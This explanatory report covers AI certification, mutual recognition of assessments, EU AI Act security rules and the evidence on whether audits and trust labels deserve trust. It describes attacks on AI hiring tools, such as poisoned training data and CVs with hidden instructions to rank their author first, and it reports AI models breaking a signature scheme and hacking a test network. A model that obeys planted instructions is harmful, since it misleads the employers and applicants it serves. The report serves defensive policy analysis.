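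The AI standards from ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC mainly set out requirements. Whether anyone abroad accepts the results of an assessment depends on accreditation bodies and governments.

### How one country comes to accept another's certificate

Accreditation bodies recognise one another through peer evaluation. Evaluators from other countries check each body against ISO/IEC 17011, and the bodies that pass agree to recognise results from the certifiers and laboratories the others have accredited. The British accreditation body UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". IAF ran the arrangement for certification and ILAC ran it for laboratories until the end of 2025. A single organisation, Global ACI, then took over both, as announced in IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Global ACI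 has members from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*.

That principle is not yet secure for AI. IAF separated two levels of recognition. Certificates are "equally reliable" if the certifiers follow the same rules, such as ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems, and "equivalent" if the certified organisations also meet the same standard. IAF's list of standards at the second level includes ISO 9001 and the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, but not ISO/IEC 42001. The list may not reflect what Global ACI has agreed since. The regional body for Asia and the Pacific, APAC (2026), includes AI management systems in an overview of its technical fields, but that doesn't establish that its members have agreed to recognise one another's work on them.

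The behaviour of certifiers also suggests that one accreditation isn't enough. BSI obtained an American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 although it already had a British and a Dutch one, and explained that the new one would give the US market confidence. If American buyers treated the British accreditation as equal, it would have added little. (The Dutch one has a more ordinary explanation, since EU law generally makes a certifier use the accreditation body of the member state where it is established.)

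Recognition between accreditation bodies doesn't oblige any government to accept a certificate. A government can accept one by referring to the bodies' recognition arrangement in its rules. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026) provides model wording, which specifies a certifier whose accreditation body has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". A buyer who copies that clause into an AI tender should first check that the arrangement covers ISO/IEC 42001.

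Where the law requires an assessment, governments usually sign a *mutual recognition agreement*. In the EU's traditional agreements, each side names bodies on its own territory that may assess products against the other side's rules. A Canadian body could then check a machine against EU law before it leaves Canada. The trade agreement the EU and Canada signed in 2016 allows this for products such as machinery, toys and electrical equipment, but AI systems were not on its list.

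The European Commission's *Article 39* allows a body from outside the EU to do the work of a notified body under the AI Act only if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body either meets the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. In the European Commission's *Recital 127*, lawmakers asked the Commission to pursue such agreements but set no deadline.

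These agreements could be hard to negotiate because they are reciprocal, and a country that requires no assessment of AI systems has little to offer European certifiers in return for access to the EU. Canada's proposed AI law lapsed in Parliament, and the United States has no general federal law on AI.

### What the company in Toronto can reuse

The company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and wants to sell its hiring tool in the EU after the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. It can do the EU assessment itself in Toronto, so no European authority has to decide whether to recognise its Canadian certifier. Faveri and colleagues contrasted mandatory third-party assessment in the EU with self-audits in Britain and the United States, but this contrast is wrong for a hiring tool.

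It does have to meet the European requirements. According to CEN, it can build EN 18286 into its existing ISO/IEC 42001 system. For the company, the work might divide like this:

| Part of the work | What it can reuse | What it must add or redo |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Training records, document control, internal audits, procedures for correcting faults | A strategy for complying with the AI Act, and coverage of the hiring tool if the certificate left it out |
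| Risks | The list of known faults and the controls against them | A fresh assessment of harm to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Tests | Results for the same version of the tool, if the test CVs resemble European ones | Tests on Polish CVs and on other groups missing from the Canadian data |
| After the sale | The system for handling complaints and monitoring errors | Procedures for reporting serious incidents to European authorities |
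| Legal steps | Some documents for the technical file | The complete file, the declaration of conformity, the CE marking, registration, and an authorised representative in the EU |

The savings are real but mostly organisational. A company that already investigates its mistakes doesn't need a second department to do so for Europe.

If the company made the stadium's face recognition system instead, it would currently need a notified body. Its Canadian certifier, however competent, couldn't take that role without an agreement under Article 39. The certifier could set up a company in an EU country and apply for designation there, or do some of the tests as a subcontractor if the notified body and the client agreed. The client could show the notified body its earlier audit reports, which might shorten the questions about management, but the body would still have to make its own decision on the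 system.

### Why Europe wrote its own standards

Amirifar and Collot, who work for the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, explain in *Bridging legislation and innovation* that the bodies' joint AI committee, JTC 21, adopts international standards where relevant to keep divergence small. But ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that by September 2024 the committee had declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context".

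The main difficulty, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), is that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and rights of individuals. The company in Toronto might put theft of its model at the top of its list of risks because a competitor could copy the product, though the theft alone may do applicants no harm. It might put a fault that hides Polish hygiene certificates near the bottom, since few applicants would ever discover it. The order would be reversed on a list of risks to people.

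The contrast is easy to overstate. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of ISO/IEC 42001, is meant to help an organisation use AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives", but it also has separate clauses on assessing the impact of AI systems. A conscientious company could find the problem with Polish CVs through that assessment, though the standard leaves the company more room to decide how much the problem matters.

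JRC also wanted standards that cover a product from its first design until after its sale, not only standards for running an organisation, and it objected that a document containing only guidance can't give a presumption of conformity. This rules out ISO/IEC 23894, the international text on AI risk management, which any organisation can customise, according to OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026).

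Europe nevertheless adopted both international texts. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is identical to the international guidance, and CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 "without any modification". The letters "EN" show only that the European bodies adopted the text, so a seller can truthfully advertise a certificate for a European AI standard that gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

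Europe could perhaps have built more directly on the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. For medical devices, it adopted the international quality standard, ISO 13485, and added annexes that link it to EU law. That was easier because ISO 13485 already covered companies that make regulated products, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers any organisation that provides or uses AI. Europe also had less experience to draw on for AI. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) observed that nobody had previously used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights.

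### Who pays for the difference

The burden is greatest for small companies, relative to their size. If adapting the tool and its paperwork to European rules costs €100,000, that is 10% of a year's European revenue for a company that earns €1 million there, but 0.1% for one that earns €100 million. Faveri and colleagues consider the rules difficult even for a team of eight to ten people with strong legal support, which most start-ups can't afford.

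They compare the situation with mobile phones in the 1990s and early 2000s, when networks used two incompatible standards, GSM and CDMA. Large companies could afford to support both, but many smaller handset makers could not. The comparison fits the cost problem well but the remedy less well, because nobody's rights depended on which radio standard a phone used.

The best argument for Europe having different standards is that a shared standard is only worth having if it protects the people the law is meant to protect. World trade rules allow for this in principle. Countries are expected to base their standards on international ones where they can, except where an international text would give too little protection. If a company had to redo its risk assessment to find out whether it was rejecting qualified Polish speakers, the work would hardly be needless duplication.

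This defence is much stronger for the standards on risk, data and accuracy than for those on routine management. A European applicant gains nothing if two auditors separately check the same training records. The EU could keep its stricter requirements and still encourage certifiers and notified bodies to share that part of the evidence.

### What mappings can and can't settle

Some governments try to reduce the confusion with *mappings*, or crosswalks, which are tables that match the parts of one framework to those of another. NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published one in 2023 that links NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to AI Verify. NIST has also published a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001.

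A mapping is useful for finding gaps. In its framework, NIST asks organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. If the company in Toronto has done this, it can use a mapping to find the related checks in AI Verify, reuse its records and see what is missing.

But two matching entries can require different amounts of work. The company might satisfy the NIST entry with a written review by its own staff, while AI Verify's software would calculate how often men and women reach the shortlist. Neither framework sets a maximum gap between the two rates. A mapping also can't show that the company did what its records describe, and it may go out of date when either framework changes.

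Linking frameworks through a series of mappings makes gaps harder to see. For example, suppose three frameworks have 100 requirements each. Meeting the first covers 80 requirements of the second, and 80 requirements of the third each match a different one in the second. A company that meets only the first framework may cover as few as 60 requirements of the third, because the 20 it misses in the second may all be among the 80 that match the third.

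Most mappings have no legal effect. Annex ZA of a harmonised standard is an exception. It links the standard's clauses to the law, and those links gain legal effect once the European Commission cites the standard. Faveri and colleagues found no authoritative mapping between different countries' regulations. Such a mapping would help companies plan, but each regulator would still have to decide whether to accept another country's evidence.

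### A five-year plan

Faveri and colleagues propose that standards bodies and international organisations work in five phases:

1. Publish shared mappings and a common description of who is responsible for what in an AI supply chain.
2. Write standards faster, with early technical reports within 18 months of a proposal.
3. Make certification the link between countries, by combining management system certificates with product certificates and extending international accreditation agreements to AI.
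4. Agree on a small common core and let each country add its own rules.
5. Bring in more small companies, Indigenous communities and poorer countries.

Their separate timetable for governments schedules cross-border integration for months 36 to 60. A government that started in January 2026 would reach that stage around the end of 2028, a year after the EU's rules for hiring tools begin to apply.

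The certification phase is the most valuable for the company in Toronto and probably the hardest. Faveri and colleagues base it partly on NanoDefine, a European project on materials made of extremely small particles. The Commission had defined these materials in 2011, but laboratories lacked a consistent way to decide which products met the definition. Researchers, companies and regulators from 11 European countries developed shared methods and checked them in several laboratories. By contrast, Greece and Italy kept separate systems for domestic and EU use, even though they had the same legal duty under INSPIRE, an EU directive on sharing geographical data.

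AI certifiers can't simply copy NanoDefine, because fairness is harder to agree on than particle size. They could start with measurements that don't require countries to agree on what harm is acceptable. For example, if laboratories in Toronto and Warsaw used the same method and the same mix of CVs to test how often a system misses hygiene certificates, the company would need only one test, even if Poland allowed a miss rate of 1% and Canada allowed 3%.

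## What does certification show about IT security?

A low error rate in ordinary use is weak evidence of security. If laboratories in Toronto and Warsaw agree on how often a hiring tool misses hygiene certificates, their figure holds for ordinary applicants, but not for attackers who write CVs to make the tool fail. Suppose a doctored CV has a 1% chance of fooling the tool. An attacker who can try 300 different versions has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it.

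*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial causes of error from non-adversarial ones. A sentence hidden in white text is an attack and a blurred scan is not, though both may produce the same wrong ranking.

### The attacks that Article 15 covers

*Article 15* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle. The systems must be resilient against outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI.

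Suppose the members of a chess club want the hiring tool to favour chess players:

- In *data poisoning*, they slip invented applications into the training data, in which the supermarket always hired the chess player.
- In *model poisoning*, they tamper with a ready-made model that the maker later builds into its tool.
- An *adversarial example* is an input designed to cause a mistake, such as a CV with a hidden instruction to rank its author first.
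- In a *confidentiality attack*, they question the finished tool to learn whose CVs it was trained on, or to copy the model.

Article 15 adds "model flaws" to this list without defining them. It sets no minimum level of resistance either, so the maker has to look to standards for the details.

### What the security standards require

JTC 21's cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, follows Article 15 closely. Under the draft, the provider works out what an attacker might want, which weaknesses the system has and which threats are realistic, then chooses measures against each type of attack. It has separate clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks, and on "red-team" tests, in which people play the attacker.

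The draft doesn't cover conventional IT security, so a provider could follow every clause and still lose its applicants' records because an administrator chose a weak password. If a protective technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use another one and justify the choice in its technical file. The draft also states that it doesn't guarantee protection against all possible attacks, and sellers of certificates would do well to tell their customers the same.

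The public enquiry on CEN's draft ended on 15 July 2026, and there was no sign of a final version by early December. Under the exceptional procedure for late AI standards, when a draft passes the enquiry and skips the formal vote, CEN and CENELEC (2025) leave the comments for the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18282, the first edition could omit an attack even if an expert pointed out the omission in July.

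ETSI has already finished its standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which contains 13 principles covering everything from design to the disposal of old models and data. Developers must test a system's security before release, provide patches where possible, and publish digital fingerprints of the model components they share so that customers can check what they receive. The standard only recommends using independent testers and repeating security tests after a major update. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation for the standard, so following it gives a developer no presumption of conformity.

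In February 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, unrelated to the British standards body) published the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)*, a voluntary set of criteria for auditing AI cloud services. An audit against it produces a report instead of a certificate. According to the German BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, the office doesn't choose the auditors or review their reports, and customers have to judge for themselves whether the service is secure enough for their purpose. The office also considers it an open question how far robustness can be audited.

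The Federal Office for Information Security has stopped updating AIC4 while international work continues. AIC4 extends C5, the office's general cloud catalogue, which got a new version in April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026). The consultancy KPMG says the new C5 is binding for assessment periods starting on or after 1 June 2027. A cloud provider may then combine current criteria for its servers with AI criteria that predate ChatGPT by almost two years.

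### How an evaluator rates an attack

A buyer can't learn from any of this how hard the product is to break. Evaluators estimate that with a method from the *Common Criteria*, an international standard for assessing the security of IT products. Laboratories use the standard mostly for products like chips, smart cards and network equipment. The EU based its own certification scheme, EUCC, on the Common Criteria and opened it in February 2025.

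The evaluator looks for ways to attack the product and scores each one on the estimated time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and access to the product it would require. A higher score means a harder attack, and the easiest attack determines the product's result.

Suppose the evaluator finds that an expert with two months and some specialised equipment could take over a camera in the stadium's face recognition system. A year later, an AI model lets a less skilled attacker do the same in a week. Under the general point table that accompanies the Common Criteria, the rating changes like this:

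| Factor | At certification | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 | One week: 1 |
| Skill | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Moderately difficult: 4 | Moderately difficult: 4 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 21 | 12 |

With 21 points, the camera resists attackers of "moderate" ability, but with 12 it resists only "basic" ones. If the attacker also needed only an ordinary laptop, the total would be 8, which is too low for any level. The total falls even though the camera hasn't changed and the evaluator made no mistake.

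AI most directly lowers the points for time and skill. It has less effect on access, so a chip that an attacker has to steal and cut open should keep its rating longer than a program anyone can reach over the internet. Most AI systems are more like the program.

An EUCC certificate can normally last up to five years. During that time, the holder has to watch for new weaknesses and analyse their effect, but this depends on somebody noticing that an attack has become easier.

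### Two defences that failed in 2026

A rating can also fall because someone finds an attack that no evaluator knew about. HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or program comes from its claimed sender. Its designers entered it in NIST's competition to find signatures that quantum computers can't forge. It survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The model discovered a symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure that earlier reviewers had missed. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64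 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that the published attack has an expected running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. If each step took equally long, the older attack would have taken about 28,000 years on the same machine. Finding the attack took money and a very capable model, but anyone with the code and a large server can now repeat it.

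Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in impressive results, but this result is easy to check by running the attack. Leiden University, whose researchers helped develop HAWK, also accepts that the weakness is real in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed the scheme. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

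Expert review is still useful. NIST holds these competitions so that people find flaws before anyone relies on a scheme, and in 2022 researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour without such a model. Mythos Preview also attacked AES, a cipher that experts have studied for about 25 years. It made the best known attack on a weakened version, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster, but that attack is still far from practical and full AES remains unbroken. Long review provides a margin of safety, and a young scheme with little margin can lose its rating very quickly.

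In the second case, the UK's AI Security Institute built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's report *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled and design-reviewed, the kind of preparation that security standards typically require. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

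Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could break into a well-guarded company with the released version.

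A security test result can quickly become outdated. A tester with only GPT-5.6 Sol could have truthfully reported that the network withstood every attack, but GPT-6 Astra would have made that report obsolete. As recently as April, it was news that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. A five-year certificate could remain valid through several such advances in AI capability.

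### One product under two laws

The maker of the hiring tool may have to satisfy a second law on security. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software on the EU market. As adopted, its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's requirements for hiring tools.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 if the product and the maker's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. An ordinary software check isn't enough to meet the last condition. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the risk assessment should consider outsiders' attempts to manipulate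 the AI system. So if the maker of the hiring tool has secured its servers but hasn't considered hidden text in CVs, it can't rely on this route.

The AI Act still governs accuracy and robustness, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) pointed out. The rule also works in only one direction, so meeting Article 15 doesn't count as meeting the Cyber Resilience Act. This makes sense because the draft standard for Article 15 leaves out conventional security.

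The maker normally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure for both sets of requirements, so the maker of a hiring tool can check the tool's security itself. But if the Cyber Resilience Act classes a product as important or critical and requires an outside security check, the maker must still get one, even if the AI Act allows self-assessment.

Some systems can't use this route. The Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, so the skin cancer software has to meet Article 15 directly. A hiring tool that recruiters use only through a website will probably fall outside the Act too.

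Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate covers them. This applies only if the scheme's reference has been published in the Official Journal. A certificate for the chip in the stadium camera, for example, would not cover poisoned training photographs.

### Assessors as targets

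A thorough assessment creates its own security risk. To check the stadium system, a notified body may need photographs of faces, design documents, access to the model and a record of which attacks worked. If it keeps such files for 40 clients, one break-in could expose them all.

The AI Act requires notified bodies to keep what they learn confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They need documented confidentiality procedures that also bind their subcontractors, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy, except towards the notifying authority. They must also meet "suitable cybersecurity requirements", which the Act doesn't specify. For voluntary certificates, ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17021-1 require certifiers to make legally enforceable commitments on confidentiality.

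Article 78 of the Act sets stricter rules for "authorities", which may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A private notified body may not count as an authority here, so a careful provider would put a deletion date in the contract.

Files are safest when the assessor never takes them away. Annex VII allows notified bodies to examine training data by remote access, and when a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of certain high-risk systems, the technical documentation must stay on its premises. The provider may then be able to watch what the assessor looks at, but for a security check that is usually a smaller problem than a stolen copy of the model, provided the assessor can still choose the tests.

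Assessors also have to be careful about how they disclose the vulnerabilities they find. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, before publishing in July. A notified body that finds a way to fool the stadium's cameras should likewise tell the maker first, and a public summary can name the type of attack without explaining how to repeat it.

### Patches, retests and the date on the certificate

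Most attackers still don't need a mathematical discovery. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI made the attacks faster and cheaper. The attackers' use of known weaknesses is a good argument for certificates that confirm sound routine practice, because a company that controls access and installs updates promptly removes many of the openings they use.

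Installing security patches promptly is a problem when a certificate covers only one exact version of a product. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports the head of the NCSC as saying that the developers of Linux, the widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in a single month. Customers should install such patches because the certified version lacks the repairs, but they then no longer have the version that the laboratory tested. A useful scheme would assess how the maker produces and checks its patches, so that an update doesn't automatically invalidate the product's assessment.

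A security certificate might support a statement such as "On 1 March 2026, version 4.2 of the hiring tool withstood the attacks that these testers tried, and its maker had a working procedure for repairing weaknesses." To judge how far it can rely on that in December, the supermarket needs to know which attacks the testers tried, which AI models they used, and what the maker has changed since. It can also use the contract to set a deadline for serious patches and to require new attack tests after every major release and whenever a much stronger AI model becomes available to attackers.

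## Do audits and certificates earn the trust they ask for?

A supermarket that buys a hiring tool can write patch deadlines and new attack tests into its contract, but the people whose CVs the tool ranks never see that contract. If they learn anything about the tool's quality, it will probably be from a label. A survey can show whether a label makes people trust an AI system more. Finding out whether labelled systems deserve more trust than unlabelled ones is much harder, because somebody has to check both kinds and compare them. That comparison matters more than the survey, because a label that raises trust in a bad hiring tool does harm.

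### What a label does to people's trust

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, matched to the population by age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then explained the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and asked for new ratings of the same AI, which now supposedly carried the label.

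| Average rating | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 |

These are small to medium effects. People still trusted a labelled AI in a high-stakes use less than an unlabelled one in a low-stakes use. The design may exaggerate the effect, because the same people answered the same question before and after reading about the label and could easily guess which way their answers were expected to move. No comparison group gave two ratings without seeing a label.

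The AI systems in the survey were imaginary, so nobody had any evidence that they were good. The label raised trust anyway, and it would presumably have done the same for a bad system.

Later results are more mixed. Glaum's *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found in the first of two thesis experiments that a label can have a positive effect. *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution behind the seal. That fits the interviews in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), where one person wanted "something centralized" to stop everyone from making up their own label. The 12 people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed also stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess.

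In those interviews, 11 of the 12 people understood the label's security criterion roughly as intended, but only two understood "fair user interaction". Some wanted an accuracy figure, which the label lacked, and worried that the label could lead to "blind trust". The label was least informative about fairness and accuracy, which a job applicant most needs to know about.

### Certified websites that were worse than the rest

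The best evidence on whether certified products deserve more trust comes from an older kind of certificate, the website privacy seal. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the seal. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software had visited about half a million websites, checked their downloads for spyware, and signed up with fresh email addresses to see how much junk mail arrived.

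By these tests, 5.4% of sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without one, so visitors had more reason to distrust a site that displayed the seal.

Bad sites can be more common among TRUSTe-certified sites than among uncertified ones, even if certification makes no site worse, because bad sites have more to gain from a seal. A well-known shop gains little because customers already trust it, while a site that plans to install spyware gains a lot. Suppose 300 of 10,000 websites are bad, and one in ten good sites (970) and three in ten bad ones (90) apply for the seal. The certifier passes every good applicant and rejects a third of the bad ones, so 60 bad sites are certified. About 5.8% of the certified sites are then bad, compared with 2.7% of the uncertified ones.

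In this example, the certifier makes no mistakes about good sites, yet sites with its seal are more likely to be bad than sites without it. The certifier would have to catch 60 of the 90 bad applicants for the two groups to be equally trustworthy, and more than 60 for the seal to help visitors.

Stricter requirements seem to help. Edelman found that BBBOnline, a competing seal, had somewhat tougher requirements and that sites holding it were slightly more trustworthy than other sites. TRUSTe also did not always recheck sites as promised after granting its seal. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a settlement over more than 1,000 cases in which TRUSTe had skipped annual recertification.

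One objection to Edelman's comparison is that TRUSTe certified privacy policies, and a site can follow its privacy policy while sending junk mail. But visitors read the seal as a sign of general honesty, much as a buyer may read an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a sign of a good product. Nobody seems to have compared certified and uncertified AI systems in this way. The closest evidence comes from New York City, where a law has required some employers to publish audits since 2023.

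### The number that New York makes employers publish

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. No other jurisdiction had required such audits of commercial software before. Enforcement began in July 2023.

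The main result is the *impact ratio*, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. In an example that accompanies the city's rules, the tool selects 215 of 412 white men and 95 of 226 Black men. The impact ratio for Black men is therefore

(95 / 226) ÷ (215 / 412) = 42.0% ÷ 52.2% ≈ 0.81.

Here are some of the other groups from the same example:

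| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

American employment lawyers use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look closer. In this example only Native American women fall below 0.8, but that gap could easily be luck, since selecting one more of them would have raised their ratio to 0.90. Black men pass, although chance alone would produce a gap as large as theirs only about once in 70 tries, so it probably isn't luck. The rule can mislead in this way when groups differ so much in size.

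The city also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This is sensible for groups as small as 17 people, but it would also remove the only ratio below 0.8 from the example.

If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked for the audit firm Holistic AI, argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the supermarket, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. But if those 50 men have the 50 highest scores and the supermarket interviews the top 50 applicants, it will interview no women.

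The rules also leave a good deal to the auditor. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, they don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, how the auditor gets access to the tool, or how to interpret the evidence. The city sets no minimum ratio, and according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the law imposes no duties on an employer whose audit finds a disparity. A supermarket could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though it could still be sued under ordinary discrimination law.

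### One tool, two employers and one audit

An employer first has to decide whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer

- relies solely on its output,
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose two supermarkets in New York use the same hiring tool. One interviews only the tool's top fifty candidates, so it needs an audit. The other gives equal weight to the tool's ranking, years of experience and available hours. Because the ranking counts no more than the other criteria, the second supermarket needs no audit, provided the ranking never overrules them. Its recruiters may still follow the ranking almost every time, but an outsider cannot see that.

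This discretion makes the law very hard to study. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell students posed as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit.

The data can't show whether the 95% of employers without a published audit were breaking the law. An employer might have no such tool, might not have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool was out of scope, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. The researchers called this "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell compliance from a violation. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that its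 tool wasn't covered.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study reported that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Not publishing makes sense for the employer, because the law's fines reach at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio on a public website is evidence for anyone who wants to bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more.

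Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 get a ratio below 0.8. Half of the 40 with good results publish them, and so does one of the 60 with bad results. Job seekers then see 21 reports, 20 of them favourable, although only 40 of the 100 audits were. The seals Edelman studied misled visitors because untrustworthy sites applied for them, whereas the audits in this example mislead job seekers because most employers with bad results don't publish them. The New York study couldn't prove that employers there had withheld bad results, but its figures are what one would expect if they had.

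More audits have appeared since. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. They reported extensive difficulty finding them, partly because the city keeps no central register.

### What the Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller's conclusion that enforcement was "ineffective".

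The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaint hotline, and three quarters of them never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department received very few complaints and had not tried to find out why. Rejected applicants are unlikely to complain about a missing audit when they don't know one is required.

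The department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, including problems with the auditors' independence, their data and their methods. The department might successfully dispute some of these, but the difference is still a good argument for reviewing companies a second time.

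The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, and more use of the city's technology office, whose expertise it had largely ignored. But it declined to research the low number of complaints, set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or investigate all the potential violations. It also denied that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. This denial carries little weight given what the Cornell students learned about missing audits, and the department has not collected the evidence that would settle the matter.

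The law may not be what limits enforcement. *Null Compliance* described the department as lacking the power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely enforced it that way.

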